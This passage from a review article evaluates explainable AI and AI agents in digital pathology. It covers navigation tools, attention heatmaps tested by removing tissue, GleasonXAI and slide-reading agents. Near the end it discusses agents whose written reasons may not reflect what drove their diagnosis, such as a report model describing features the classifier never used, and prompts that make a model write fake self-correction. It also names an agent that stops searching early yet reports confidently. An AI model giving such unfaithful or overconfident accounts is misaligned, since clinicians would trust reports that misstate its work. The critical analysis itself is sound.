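All three errors with xPath happened because participants spent most of their effort on the evidence the software had listed and missed features it had failed to detect. One participant "got caught up in looking at the boxes" and forgot to examine the rest of the case.

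xPath was also slower, because participants kept their usual routine and checked the software's evidence on top of it. They nevertheless felt that it took much less effort, and all 12 preferred it. (The 2020 paper gives an average effort score of 0.91 on a scale that starts at 1, so that number must contain an error.) Feeling faster and being faster are different things, and a hospital buying software to shorten its queue needs the second.

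The test cases limit what the timings can show. A real case has more than ten slides, but the researchers cut each test case down to two squares of tissue about 7.5 mm wide, and an expert made sure these contained what was needed for the diagnosis. This removed most of the searching, where software should save the most time, and the risk that the decisive tissue is on a slide nobody opens.

### NaviPath: from the whole slide down to one cell

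NaviPath addresses how pathologists search a scan. For *Augmenting Pathologists with NaviPath* (2023), Gu, Wang and colleagues first asked six pathology professionals to look for mitoses on a scan, then interviewed them and showed them mock-ups. All six followed the usual order, picking a few areas at under 50×, examining those at about 200× and going to 400× only to judge a suspicious cell. They chose areas partly by how crowded the cells were, since crowded tissue is more likely to contain mitoses.

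People got lost at high magnification, where one patch of tumour looks much like another. So some panned carefully back and forth across the whole area, which is tiring and mostly shows fields without mitoses.

NaviPath provides numbered boxes at each of the three stages:

1. **Local boxes** are about 2.5 mm wide and visible on the whole slide.
2. **High-power boxes** are about 0.4 mm wide, roughly one microscope field. Up to 36 fit inside a local box.
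3. **Cell boxes** are 0.06 mm wide and mark a single suspected mitosis.

Boxes with lower numbers have higher priority. The ranking combines three scores: how many cells the area has, how likely it looks to contain mitoses at 200×, and how many mitoses the software counted at 400×. Users can change the weight of each score with sliders, and a fourth slider adjusts the mitosis detector's sensitivity. Double-clicking a box zooms in on it, and numbered markers at the edge of the screen let users jump to boxes that are out of view.

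Each larger box has a short description, such as "very cellular", and each cell box a card with the probability, confidence level and saliency map.

### Testing NaviPath

Fifteen pathology professionals from five medical centres in two countries, thirteen of them residents, tried NaviPath. Each searched one scan by hand and a different one with NaviPath, because pathologists can remember a tumour's outline for months. Gu and colleagues also scored the software working alone, with no human judging its detections.

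| Average | By hand | Software alone | With NaviPath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision (marked cells that were mitoses) | 40% | 64% | 78% |
| Sensitivity (mitoses that were marked) | 18% | 51% | 61% |
| Mitoses in the areas viewed, per minute | 0.7 | – | 1.7 |
| Time per scan | 10 min 27 s | – | 13 min 8 s |

The advantage over searching by hand is large and statistically significant for both precision and sensitivity. The advantage over the software alone is not significant, so it is unclear whether the pathologists improved on the detector's accuracy. Gu and colleagues also scored the software only within the areas that participants visited, so these figures don't measure how accurately it would report on whole slides by itself.

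The figure of "more than twice the mitoses per minute" also needs careful interpretation. The researchers counted mitoses in the areas that participants visited, whether or not the participants noticed them, so a tool that takes people straight to the tissue with the most mitoses will almost automatically do well on this measure. Participants didn't finish sooner with the tool, and probably took longer, although that difference could be due to chance.

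The areas participants visited with NaviPath had about seven times as many mitoses per field as those they visited when navigating by hand. People miss more targets when targets are rare, and Gu and colleagues think this effect is the main reason sensitivity rose.

According to the logs, the median participant panned 95 times and zoomed 37 times when searching by hand, but panned once and zoomed 6 times with NaviPath. The median participant opened 27 high-power boxes, which cover about 5 mm², or roughly 1% of an average scan including its bare glass. This is enough for a mitotic count, which needs only ten fields, but it would be a poor way to look for anything else.

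Three people searched one scan by hand. Their paths hardly overlapped, and all three missed a corner with many mitoses. Three others searched the same scan with NaviPath. Their paths were much more alike, and two of them reached that corner. This consistency helps when the software is right, but if it misses an area, all of its users may miss it too.

The scans came from dog breast tumours because a public set with every mitosis marked was available. All were the same type of tumour, which the detector had also been trained on. The 18% sensitivity by hand is also a low baseline that came mostly from residents, so experienced pathologists might gain less.

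### Four design rules in practice

Both prototypes move through magnifications in the same order as a pathologist, let the user overrule the software, show evidence on request and keep the whole slide available. The tests support some of these design choices more strongly than others.

The evidence is strongest for following the order of magnification. Participants gave NaviPath's high-power and cell boxes 6.5 out of 7 for usefulness, the highest scores of any feature. In 2026, the Japanese stomach biopsy tool in *Development of an artificial intelligence-based computer-aided detection system* followed the same order with three overlays. Two have a low threshold and mark wide areas, and one of these also picks out signet ring cells, cancer cells that can be scattered singly. The third has a high threshold and marks only the most suspicious tissue, to help with the final decision at high power.

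The third overlay shows why one set of marks doesn't work equally well at every magnification. It detected 91.8% of cancers when the pathologist zoomed in but only 87.8% at low power, where some marks were too small to see. Its specificity was 100%, so a mark can be trusted. The developers wrongly take this to mean that a slide without marks has no cancer, but the overlay left 8 of 98 cancers unmarked even at high power.

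With the overlays, five pathologists' sensitivity rose from 92.0% to 93.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. They used the overlays on a second read, so the experiment didn't test whether the low-power marks help people search. The developers have since begun a larger study with more than 700 samples and eight pathologists.

Overruling the software only works if the controls behave predictably. Most NaviPath users set the sliders once and left them alone, partly because moving a slider sometimes changed nothing and they couldn't tell whether that was a fault. Many turned the sensitivity up because they would rather dismiss false alarms than miss a mitosis, a preference xPath users also stated. But when the researchers set NaviPath's detector to catch 85% of mitoses, it raised 3.6 false alarms for each real one.

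*iSight* (2026), a tool for judging antibody stains, gives users a different kind of control by serving as a second read, after which they can keep or change their own answers. When eight pathologists used it this way on 200 small images, their accuracy rose, but only to 70% for the stain's location, 60% for its strength and 56% for its extent.

Showing evidence on request keeps the screen simple, and some NaviPath users needed very little of it. Four ignored the written descriptions and went by the box numbers. Others opened a cell's card when they were unsure, and one described it as "confirmatory". This use is worrying because the card, like HistoMapr's "Why?" panel, gives the software's case for a mitosis and nothing against it. It is therefore more likely to reassure a doubtful pathologist than to correct a mistaken one.

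Checking the evidence also takes time, as xPath's timings show. *Agentic systems in computational pathology*, a 2026 review, recommends a short summary linked to regions of the slide, with the detailed log available on request. It also advises developers to measure review time, since checking every step could cancel out the time saved.

Pathologists need access to the whole slide, but access alone is not enough. Every xPath user could open the rest of the tissue, yet three still missed what the software had missed. NaviPath users couldn't add regions to the list and had to examine any other area by hand. Gu and colleagues suggest that pathologists should first look over the slide and form an impression, then use the software to check it. This would protect against missed areas but take more time.

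*An interactive and explainable AI approach to improve human-machine teaming* (Chen, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) describes software that avoids part of this problem in cytology, the study of loose cells. The software analyses every cell on the slide, sorts the cells into groups by appearance and applies readable rules to the mix of groups. The explanation therefore covers the whole sample, and the user can inspect each group. The software classified 87.5% of uveal melanomas (a cancer of the eye) correctly. Pathologists liked it, but their approval is weak evidence that they would catch its errors.

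Small studies from few hospitals are common in this field. All 15 participants in *Do explainable AI (XAI) methods improve the acceptance of AI*, which compares explanations for prostate cancer grading, came from one hospital department. In the xPath and NaviPath studies, the designers also ran the sessions, taught participants to use the tools and interviewed them afterwards. They called the tools "system 1" and "system 2" to avoid bias, but participants could easily guess which one was new, and people tend to be polite about a tool when its designers interview them.

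The comparison with ordinary viewers may also have made both prototypes look better than they are. In *A comparative usability assessment of computer input devices* (Rogers, Vedaraju and colleagues, 2025), 38 pathologists and trainees tried ten ways of moving around a slide, and 63% said they would need an alternative to dragging with a mouse. Many preferred a video game controller or a large trackball. A better controller may therefore save some of the same effort as xPath and NaviPath without any AI. Seven of the 12 xPath participants still preferred a microscope to a screen, and neither study compared its prototype with a microscope.

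## Heatmaps and named tissue patterns: do they show what the model used?

Some of xPath's saliency maps highlighted the wrong part of a cell, and attention heatmaps raise the same problem for a whole slide. They are the most common explanation for software that learns from slide-level diagnoses, partly because the model already computes the attention weights to make its prediction. They often look right, with red covering the tumour, so a pathologist will naturally take the red area as the reason for the result. Researchers can test whether it is by removing the red tissue and rerunning the model, and attention heatmaps have mostly done badly on this test.

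### From attention weights to a heatmap

Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, proposed the attention-weighted average that most slide software still builds on. The small network that sets the weights works in two steps. It turns the features of patch *k*, hₖ, into a raw score, sₖ, and then turns the score into the patch's weight, aₖ:

sₖ = wᵀ tanh(V hₖ)

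aₖ = exp(sₖ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

The model learns *V* and *w* in training. *V* recombines the features, tanh squeezes each result to between −1 and 1, and *w* adds them up into one score. The second line is a softmax, which makes the scores positive and scales them to add up to 1. It also exaggerates differences, so a raw score 2.2 points higher gives a patch nine times the weight. A common variant, gated attention, multiplies the tanh term by another learned term between 0 and 1.

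The final classifier, which turns the averaged features *z* into a result, is often just one more weighted sum, with learned weights *c* and a constant *b*:

score = b + c·z = b + a₁(c·h₁) + a₂(c·h₂) + … + aₙ(c·hₙ)

Each patch contributes the product of its attention weight, aₖ, and the classifier's evidence from that patch, c·hₖ, which can count for or against cancer. An attention heatmap shows only the attention weight.

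*V*, *w* and *c* are the same for every slide, but the heatmap's colour scale is not. *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning* (2026) rescales the weights within each slide to run from 0 to 1 and uses warmer colours for higher values. The highest-weighted patch on every slide, including healthy ones, is therefore red, whether it holds half of the total weight or barely more than its neighbours.

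Here is an invented slide with only two patches, where *b* is zero:

| Patch | Attention weight | Evidence for cancer | Contribution to score | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | Red |
| B | 0.1 | 20 | 2 | Blue |

A score of 2 corresponds to an 88% probability of cancer. The whole score comes from patch B, but the heatmap highlights patch A. Removing A increases B's weight to 1 and raises the probability to almost 100%. Removing B instead leaves a score of 0, or a 50% probability. The heatmap also doesn't show whether a patch raises or lowers the probability. If patch A had evidence of −1, it would lower the probability to 75% and still be red.

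Real models are probably not this bad in most cases, because a model does better in training when the heavy weights fall on useful patches, but nothing in the formula guarantees it. Ilse and colleagues wrote that high weights should "ideally" fall on the diseased patches of a positive slide, and they called attention a proxy for a patch-level score. They aimed to give doctors regions of interest along with the diagnosis.

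### Removing tissue and running the model again

Kaczmarzyk, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for computational pathology identifies model limitations and tissue biomarkers*, tested such models with a toolkit called HIPPO. An attention model treats a slide as an unordered pile of patches, and the pile can be any size. The researchers could therefore take patches out, or add patches from another slide, without painting grey boxes over the tissue or generating fake tissue. They chose the patches in three ways:

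- **Expert knowledge.** They removed or added every patch in a tumour that pathologists had outlined.
- **Attention.** They removed the patches with the highest weights.
- **Search.** A program tries removing each patch in turn, discards the one with the strongest effect on the output, and starts again with the rest.

The search is thorough but slow. Finding the most influential 1% of a slide with 10,000 patches takes about a million model runs, although removing patches in batches reduces that number.

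The main experiments used CAMELYON16, a public set of lymph node slides, some containing breast cancer that has spread. Its test set has 80 slides without cancer and 49 with it. Kaczmarzyk and colleagues built detectors on six different pretrained networks for turning patches into features. They trained five copies of each detector and kept the one that did best on the test slides, so the accuracy figures below are flattering. (Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity.)

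| Pretrained network | Balanced accuracy on the real slides | Small metastases detected after transfer to healthy slides | Healthy slides on which one added tumour patch went undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNI | 100% | 96% | 33 of 80 |
| Virchow2 | 96% | 85% | 24 of 80 |
| Phikon | 96% | 91% | 0 of 80 |
| REMEDIS | 95% | 75% | 0 of 80 |
| CTransPath | 89% | 93% | 28 of 80 |
| RetCCL | 77% | 40% | 0 of 80 |

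The UNI detector classified every real slide correctly but missed the single tumour patch 41% of the time. This result is narrow because the researchers used the same patch throughout, 0.13 mm wide and cut from one large tumour. RetCCL always caught the patch, yet missed 60% of the real small metastases. Doctors staging breast cancer also usually count a deposit under 0.2 mm as isolated tumour cells, not a metastasis.

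In a more worrying experiment, the program added tumour patches one at a time, always choosing the patch that raised the probability of cancer least, until the detector reported cancer. In some cases it could add 1.5 mm² of tumour before that happened. This is a worst case, since no real tumour consists only of its least recognisable patches. But most of the undetected patches looked much like the ones the detectors recognised.

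In the opposite test, the researchers removed all the tumour from the slides. A detector that relies on tumour cells should then find no cancer, but the UNI detector still called cancer on 27% of these slides, and on 41% of those that had contained a large metastasis. Removing a further millimetre of tissue around each tumour reduced the 27% to 12%. The detector may have learned how cancer changes the tissue next to it, which is a real clue, or it may have learned only roughly where cancer ends. Either way, some of its cancer results come from tissue in which a pathologist would find no cancer cells.

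### How often attention points to the wrong place

Kaczmarzyk and colleagues also tested whether heatmaps would reveal a shortcut they had planted. They added a blue square 0.77 mm wide to every healthy slide, imitating a mark from a pathologist's pen, and trained a new detector. It scored 100%, and its heatmaps highlighted the tumours on the cancer slides. But when the researchers removed the tumours, the predictions didn't change. The detector had learned that a slide without blue has cancer, and the heatmaps of cancer slides couldn't show this because there was no square to highlight. Heatmaps of the healthy slides might have revealed the square, so anyone auditing a model should look at heatmaps of both healthy and cancer slides.

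For ordinary data, the best numbers come from two models that predict a cancer patient's risk of death. The researchers removed the 1% of patches with the most attention and checked whether the predicted risk rose or fell. In 30 of 67 high-risk melanoma slides (45%) and 102 of 256 high-risk breast cancer slides (40%), the most-attended tissue had been pushing the predicted risk down. A pathologist would have taken this tissue, shown in red on the heatmap, for the dangerous part of the tumour. The reverse error was rarer, occurring in 10% of low-risk melanoma slides and 8% of low-risk breast cancer slides.

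Both models were weak. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients, the melanoma model scored 0.56 and the breast cancer model scored 0.67. Attention may follow the evidence more closely in better models.

The last test used 38 brain tumour slides on which a model had missed a mutation in the IDH gene. Removing the 20% of patches that the search selected as responsible for the error corrected 76% of the errors, while removing the 20% with the most attention corrected 16%. The comparison favours the search, because it picks patches for the same effect that the test measures, but 16% is still a poor result for a method that people use to explain errors. On one slide the two sets of patches overlapped by 89%, so they would look nearly the same on the screen. But removing the search's patches raised the model's predicted probability of a mutation from 24% to 93%, while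 removing the high-attention patches raised it only to 30%.

Removing patches with HIPPO can create a slide that could not have come from a real patient, and the method can't show which cells within a patch mattered. It also works only on models that ignore where each patch sits on the slide.

### Testing six kinds of heatmap

The best evidence that attention's problems are widespread comes from Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attention Heatmaps*. They compared six ways of scoring patches across 60 combinations of dataset, pretrained network and model design, with a test called patch flipping:

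1. Rank the patches by their heatmap score and divide them into 100 equal groups.
2. Remove the groups one by one, highest scores first, and record the model's output each time.
3. Start again with the full slide and remove the lowest scores first.
4. Subtract the average output in step 2 from the average output in step 3.

If the heatmap is faithful, the output drops quickly in step 2 and stays high in step 3, so the difference is large. For example, averages of 0.30 and 0.85 would give a difference of 0.55. A random ranking should give about zero.

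Three methods did consistently well:

- **Single** gives the model one patch at a time and uses the output as that patch's score. In the two-patch example, A would score 50% and B almost 100%.
- **Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP)** starts from the model's output and divides it backwards through the network, layer by layer, until every patch has a positive or negative share.
- **Integrated gradients** measures how sensitive the output is to each patch's features at many points between a blank input and the real one, and adds up the results.

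The researchers ranked six methods and a random baseline on every slide, from 1 (best) to 7. Single averaged 1.8, LRP 2.1 and integrated gradients 2.8. The other three, including attention, averaged between 4.4 and 5.9 and overall did little better than the random baseline. Attention was more competitive on classification tasks, which include detecting tumours, than on predicting survival or a continuous measurement. It therefore probably performs less poorly in the diagnostic tools that pathologists are most likely to use.

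I give this study a fair amount of weight because it covers many settings and used recent networks. The same group had earlier adapted LRP for slides, yet the simpler Single method did slightly better, which is some reassurance against bias. Two of the authors co-founded Aignostics, a pathology AI company, and a third works there. One weakness is that the later steps of the test run the model on very little tissue. The researchers argue that this is fair because these models accept any number of patches, but 1% of a slide doesn't look much like the training data. The methods also score patches one by one, so they can miss cases where two areas matter only in combination.

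The group also checked some heatmaps against laboratory readings of gene activity for each patch on four breast cancer slides. They trained a model only on regional totals of these readings, then compared its heatmaps with the patch readings. For one gene, FASN, the three better methods matched the readings well on three of the four slides (correlations of 0.54 to 0.78). Attention did worse for both genes tested. Four slides is a very small sample, but heatmaps can rarely be checked against an independent measurement.

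### Newer methods from 2025 and 2026

Some developers have tried to fix the flaws in attention. *Probabilistic smooth attention for deep multiple instance learning in medical imaging* (2025) gives each patch a range of plausible weights instead of one. Like its competitors, it sometimes puts high attention on healthy tissue, but those patches tend to have a wide range, so the software can flag them as doubtful. No method in its comparison found all of the cancer. *CAR-MIL* (2026) uses the counterfactual idea during training to constrain the attention weights.

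*ReaMIL* (2026) measures how few patches are enough for the model to reach its diagnosis. A small set could be very practical for a pathologist, who can check six patches but not thousands. Even when a few patches are enough, there may be other evidence elsewhere on the slide.

Even a perfectly faithful heatmap shows where the evidence is but not which feature of the tissue counted, as *SCALE* (2026) points out. A red area might be red because of the shape of the nuclei, the crowding of the cells or the colour of the stain. MoPaDi, the tool in *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*, uses an image generator to make altered versions of a tissue image, so that a researcher can see which visual changes go with a different prediction. However, the generator may change other features as well. Kaczmarzyk and colleagues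 avoided generated tissue because nobody had shown that it could be realistic enough across a whole slide.

### Why developers keep using heatmaps

One defence of attention heatmaps is that they highlight the right tissue. *Initialization matters in few-shot adaptation of vision-language models for histopathological image classification* (2026) shows a heatmap of a lung cancer slide that largely overlaps with a pathologist's outline of the tumour. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2026) makes a similar comparison on a lymph node slide and finds that gradient-based maps follow the true outline more closely.

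I think this is a good defence of heatmaps as a search aid. If the red area reliably covers the tumour, it saves the pathologist time whether or not it explains the prediction. But this doesn't defend heatmaps as explanations, because the detector trained on blue squares also highlighted the tumours without using them. Judging a heatmap as a search aid also requires knowing what share of tumours it marks over many slides, which a single well-chosen picture can't show.

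*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review, notes that attention is also practical because it needs only slide-level labels, adds almost no computation and is generally more stable than gradient-based methods. The review warns that a high attention weight doesn't imply a causal role, that differences between stains or scanners can shift the weights, and that high attention is harder to interpret on negative slides.

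The other main defence of heatmaps is that they help developers audit a model, which was the purpose of the earliest explanation methods, according to *Do explainable AI (XAI) methods improve the acceptance of AI*. In one of HIPPO's experiments, for example, the CTransPath detector missed a metastasis, and its heatmap showed strong attention on fat. The researchers suspected that the fat had caused the miss, and when they removed it, the detector found the cancer. Adding the same fat to 48 other cancer slides turned between one and five correct results into misses, depending on the detector. *Towards interpretable prediction of recurrence risk in breast cancer* also uses attention maps for a preliminary look and then tests with HIPPO.

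Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues used LRP to audit a model that predicts human papillomavirus (HPV) infection in head and neck cancers. They counted the cells in the most relevant 10% of each slide. In one group of slides, many of these were inflammatory cells outside the tumour. Every slide in that group came from the tonsil, a common site for HPV-related cancer, so the model may have been recognising the tonsil rather than the infection, a kind of shortcut that only shows up across many slides.

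An auditor can compare slides, remove tissue and rerun the model, while a pathologist with one case open usually has only the heatmap and is likely to interpret it to fit what they already expect.

### GleasonXAI: reasons in pathologists' own terms

Developers can also build the explanation into the model's calculation. Mittmann, Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues (2025) did this for Gleason grading in *Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer*. In the Gleason system, pathologists grade prostate cancer by the shape of its glands. Pattern 3 has separate, recognisable glands, and pattern 5 has almost none.

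Their model, GleasonXAI, first labels each pixel with a named tissue pattern, such as "poorly formed glands". Each name belongs to one Gleason pattern, and the model adds up the probabilities. For example, a pixel might come out like this:

| Named pattern | Probability | Gleason pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Individual glands | 0.40 | 3 |
| Poorly formed glands | 0.35 | 4 |
| Glomeruloid glands (with a tuft of cells inside) | 0.15 | 4 |
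| Benign tissue | 0.10 | None |

Gleason pattern 4 scores highest, at 0.50. This step is exact, like xPath's grading rule, so the names determine the grade. In this invented example, the most likely name is "individual glands", which belongs to pattern 3. A display that showed only the top name for each pixel, as the researchers' example images do, would therefore give a reason that contradicts the grade.

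The explanation is also exact only down to the named patterns. A neural network decides which pixels are "poorly formed glands", and it need not use the shape of the glands to do so. A removal test or an altered image could check this, but the researchers measured agreement with pathologists instead.

The training data were 1,015 tissue cores, small discs of tissue that laboratories mount in rows on one slide. The international team included 54 pathologists with a median of 15 years' experience, 47 of whom marked the reasons. Three pathologists marked each core. They often disagreed, so Mittmann and colleagues used soft labels. If two of the three chose "poorly formed glands" and one chose "individual glands", the model learned a target of 67% and 33%. A majority vote would have discarded the minority view, as well as the 14% of tissue pixels on which all three gave different answers.

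Soft labels improved accuracy considerably. The Dice score measures accuracy here, and it is 1 when the model's areas and the pathologists' areas overlap perfectly and 0 when they don't overlap at all. Among models trained on named patterns with one standard method, those with soft labels averaged 0.63 across the Gleason patterns, compared with 0.17 for those with majority votes.

GleasonXAI scored 0.713 over all pixels, against 0.691 for conventional models that learned the Gleason patterns directly. The gain is small and rests on three training runs of each, so it is safer to conclude that explainability did not reduce accuracy. This is still useful, because people often assume that explainable models perform worse.

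### How far pathologists agree on the reasons

The pathologists agreed less as the labels became more detailed. All three gave the same Gleason pattern for 61% of the tissue pixels, the same named pattern for 45%, and the same detailed sub-pattern for 30%. The 61% figure is probably too high, because the pathologists could see an existing Gleason grade for each area when labeling it, although they could disagree with that grade.

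Agreement also varied a lot between patterns. On whether a pattern was present anywhere in a core, Fleiss' kappa was 0.61 for individual glands and 0.50 for poorly formed glands, but 0.18 for compressed glands and 0.15 for single cells. For the four rarest patterns, at least 88% of the marked pixels were marked by only one of the three pathologists.

A pathologist who disagrees with a label such as "compressed glands" may have caught an error, or the disagreement may be the kind pathologists often have with each other. The grade can be right in either case. The named patterns are therefore more reliable for starting a discussion of the tissue than for testing the software.

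GleasonXAI also never chose three of the rare patterns as its most likely answer: glomeruloid glands, single cells and comedonecrosis (dead tissue inside a nest of tumour cells). Pathologists use comedonecrosis to judge how dangerous a cancer is, and they can't assume it is absent just because the model doesn't name it. The model mostly mistook these three for others within the same Gleason pattern, so the errors affect its explanation more than its grade.

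GleasonXAI's main experiments used tissue cores, which someone had already selected, so they didn't test whether the model can find cancer in a large biopsy. When the researchers ran it on whole slides, they called the results promising but found that it needed work, especially on false alarms for pattern 5, the most aggressive. *Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification* (Sun, van Midden and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that starts from the whole slide. Its explanation is built in, the user can intervene, and it performed about as well as leading slide models on two public datasets.

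### Checking a doubtful result

Suppose a program classifies a prostate biopsy as cancer because of benign glands that the needle crushed. An attention heatmap may show red on the crushed glands or somewhere else, and the pathologist can't tell whether red counted for or against cancer. An LRP map, if faithful, would mark the glands as evidence for cancer, and a pathologist who recognised the damage could discount the result. The label "poorly formed glands" would be more helpful still, because it shows what the program probably mistook the crushed glands for.

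A missed cancer is harder to catch from these explanations. The attention heatmap will still have a red spot, probably on something harmless, and an LRP map will show little evidence for cancer anywhere. GleasonXAI labels every piece of tissue, so it would label the tumour "benign tissue". A pathologist who looked there could see that this was wrong, but the label gives them no reason to look.

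## AI agents that choose where to look and write out their reasons

A heatmap leaves the pathologist to work out why an area is red, whereas newer tools write out the reason. The first of these were conversational assistants built on vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. With PathChat (2024), the pathologist still does all the searching, then cuts an image out of the slide and asks, for example, what the most likely diagnosis is.

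An agent also takes over the search. In pathology, this is usually a language model connected to a slide viewer. The model requests a view at some position and magnification, uses it to choose the next view, and finally writes a diagnosis that cites the views.

### One slide, step by step

Chen, Weishaupt and colleagues (2025), in *A Clinical-Grade Agentic and Generative AI-driven Copilot for Human Pathology*, present an agent system called SlideSeek, built at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. Their main example is a thyroid slide with follicular carcinoma. The cells of this cancer can look the same as those of a harmless adenoma, and pathologists tell the two apart by whether the tumour has grown through its capsule or into blood vessels. The decisive spot can therefore be tiny. SlideSeek works like this:

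1. A "supervisor" model (OpenAI's o1) receives a small picture of the whole slide, the coordinates of each piece of tissue, the organ and the patient's sex. It writes down some hypotheses and a plan.
2. The supervisor gives tasks to several "explorer" models (GPT-4o). A task names an area by its coordinates, a magnification and the features to look for.
3. The explorers request views from the slide viewer. PathChat+, a newer version of PathChat, describes the tissue in each view.
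4. The supervisor reads the explorers' findings, revises its hypotheses and hands out new tasks.
5. When the supervisor judges that it has enough evidence, it stops the search and picks up to ten views.
6. PathChat+ looks at those views and gives a main diagnosis and two alternatives.
7. Another model writes the report, linking each feature it mentions to a marked region.

Most of the tissue on the thyroid slide looked benign at low magnification, but SlideSeek's explorer agents found invasive cancer at high magnification, and the system got the diagnosis right.

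SlideSeek examined an average of 47 regions per slide, 12 of them at high power. A typical slide in the test had about 1,000 tiles of tissue at 20×, so the software examined only a small fraction of the tissue close up. This makes step 5 the riskiest, because the supervisor decides when to stop and no rule requires it to cover a minimum area. Before calling a follicular tumour benign, a pathologist has to check the capsule all the way round. An agent could stop earlier, call the tumour an adenoma and write a sensible report about the parts it had examined.

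### How often SlideSeek is right

The test set had 150 slides covering 52 kinds of tumour. One pathologist marked each answer as right or wrong. For comparison, PathChat+ also diagnosed each case from ten tumour images that software and people had picked beforehand.

| | Main diagnosis correct | Correct diagnosis among the three |
|---|---|---|
| PathChat+ with ten chosen tumour images | 80.0% | 93.3% |
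| SlideSeek with the whole slide | 80.0% | 92.0% |
| SlideSeek with a weaker supervisor | 72.0% | 91.3% |
| SlideSeek with a weaker supervisor and weaker explorers | 68.7% | 88.0% |

The first two rows show the most impressive result. SlideSeek had to find the tumour itself, and it did as well as PathChat+ did when someone had already found it. But every slide contained a tumour, so the test didn't measure how often SlideSeek reports cancer in healthy tissue. The slides also came from the hospital that supplied much of the training material, so results elsewhere may be worse.

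The paper's title calls the system "clinical-grade", which goes well beyond this evidence. No pathologist diagnosed the same 150 slides or used SlideSeek on a case. Chen, Weishaupt and colleagues describe their evaluation as retrospective and say the system needs testing in real clinical work.

SlideSeek also labels its confidence in each diagnosis. It was right on 82.7% of the 127 slides it labelled high-confidence and 65.2% of the other 23, a difference that could be due to chance. The label does little to filter out errors, because 22 of the 30 wrong diagnoses were labelled high-confidence.

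### Learning where to look from pathologists

SlideSeek relies on a general-purpose model to decide how to search a slide. In *Pathology-CoT*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that this is the weak point, because pathologists learn to search by practice and textbooks don't describe it. They recorded eight Stanford pathologists viewing 137 lymph node slides from patients with bowel cancer. Their agent, Pathology-o3, uses a small detector, trained on these recordings, to propose regions. A vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then describes each region and summarizes the findings. The work appeared in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in 2026. In Live Science's *AI trained to 'think' like human pathologists may be better at spotting cancer*, published that September, co-author Zhi Huang compared the method to a rescue helicopter that scans the landscape before it swoops in.

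The 2025 version reports that Pathology-o3 found 97.6% of the positive cases in a set of 321 Swedish slides, while Gemini without the detector's guidance found 7.8%. In a separate analysis, models that chose their own regions did badly. Their choices were scattered and overlapped little with what a senior pathologist had viewed. Both results suggest that the main difficulty was finding the right tissue. In another experiment, a model guided by the learned regions did nearly as well as one guided by the pathologist's regions.

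But 37% of Pathology-o3's positive results on the Swedish slides were false alarms. The Stanford figures are harder to interpret because Wang and colleagues report 100% recall (sensitivity), 84.5% precision and 75.4% accuracy, which can't all describe the same decisions. If the agent missed nothing, its only errors were false alarms, so with 84.5% precision its accuracy would be at least 84.5%.

They also excluded multiple instance learning models from the comparison, arguing that such models scan every patch and don't search as a person does. That is a fair description, but a hospital choosing a lymph node detector would want to know which approach works better.

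Only one of these systems, *PathFinder*, has been compared directly with pathologists. It uses four agents, for triage, navigation, description and diagnosis, and its navigation is based on the skin biopsy viewing logs. Ghezloo (2024), in *Integrating Human Expertise and Multi-Modal AI in Digital Pathology*, found in those logs that pathologists who spent longer on the important regions were more often right. PathFinder's developers report that it beat the pathologists' average by 9% at classifying melanoma. Many individual pathologists also beat that average, so the result doesn't show that the software outperforms an expert in skin disease.

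### Pathologists who see only the agent's views

*Agentic Visual Reasoning in Whole-Slide Pathology Images via Active Perception* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a reader study. Its agent, AdaptivePath, searches at 2.5×, 5× and 10×, keeps the five most abnormal-looking regions at each level and takes four closer views within each region. It learned to recognize abnormal regions from 6,352 patches whose labels six pathologists had checked.

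Chen, Liu and colleagues gave pathologists sets of images from breast cancer slides and asked them to answer questions from those images alone. The pathologists didn't know how the images had been chosen. One of the rival methods was *PathAgent* (2025), which retrieves regions by matching them to a text query.

| Who or what chose the images | Pathologists' accuracy |
|---|---|
| Another pathologist | 89.7% |
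| AdaptivePath | 82.9% |
| PathAgent | 50.9% |
| Random choice | 34.3% |

This is a good experiment because it isolates the choice of regions. AdaptivePath's choices scored about seven points lower than a pathologist's, and PathAgent's scored almost 40 points lower. Any tool that gives pathologists a shortlist of regions should have to pass a test like this.

The pathologists never saw the agent's written reasoning and couldn't open the rest of the slide, so the test doesn't show how they would perform with the finished tool.

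AdaptivePath was weaker at interpreting tissue than at finding it. By itself, it correctly answered 60.8% of the full set of breast questions from which the test took its sample. The two figures cover different questions, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is big enough to suggest that pathologists may get more from the regions it selects than from its conclusions.

Results for other agents depend a lot on who runs the test. *Navigating Gigapixel Pathology Images with Large Multimodal Models* (2025) presents GIANT, which lets a general-purpose model pan and zoom, and reports that it beat chat models built for pathology. In Chen, Liu and colleagues' tests on breast slides, however, GIANT scored 45.0%, while SlideChat, one of the specialised models, scored 54.1%.

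### Are the written reasons the real ones?

*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a survey of medical agents, treats the record of an agent's movements as an explanation in itself. That record is reliable only about where the software looked. SlideSeek bases its final diagnosis on at most ten views plus the organ and the patient's sex, so a pathologist can see all the tissue used in that step, which is more than an attention heatmap offers.

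SlideSeek's written reasons may not reflect what led to its diagnosis, because PathChat+ makes the diagnosis from the images and a different model writes the report afterwards. The report might mention nuclear grooves when PathChat+ had responded to the colour of the stain, and nothing in the design would prevent this. The supervisor's reasoning may also matter less than it appears to. When Chen, Weishaupt and colleagues replaced the supervisor with a weaker model, the share of slides with the right answer among the three diagnoses hardly changed.

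Developers can also train or prompt a model to produce text that sounds like reasoning. The prompts behind *CPathAgent* (2025) told a language model to think like an experienced pathologist examining the images in real time, and to allow for "thought repetition and correction". The software may therefore write "on closer inspection, this may be inflammation" only because it was following a style instruction, though a pathologist would naturally assume that it had changed its assessment.

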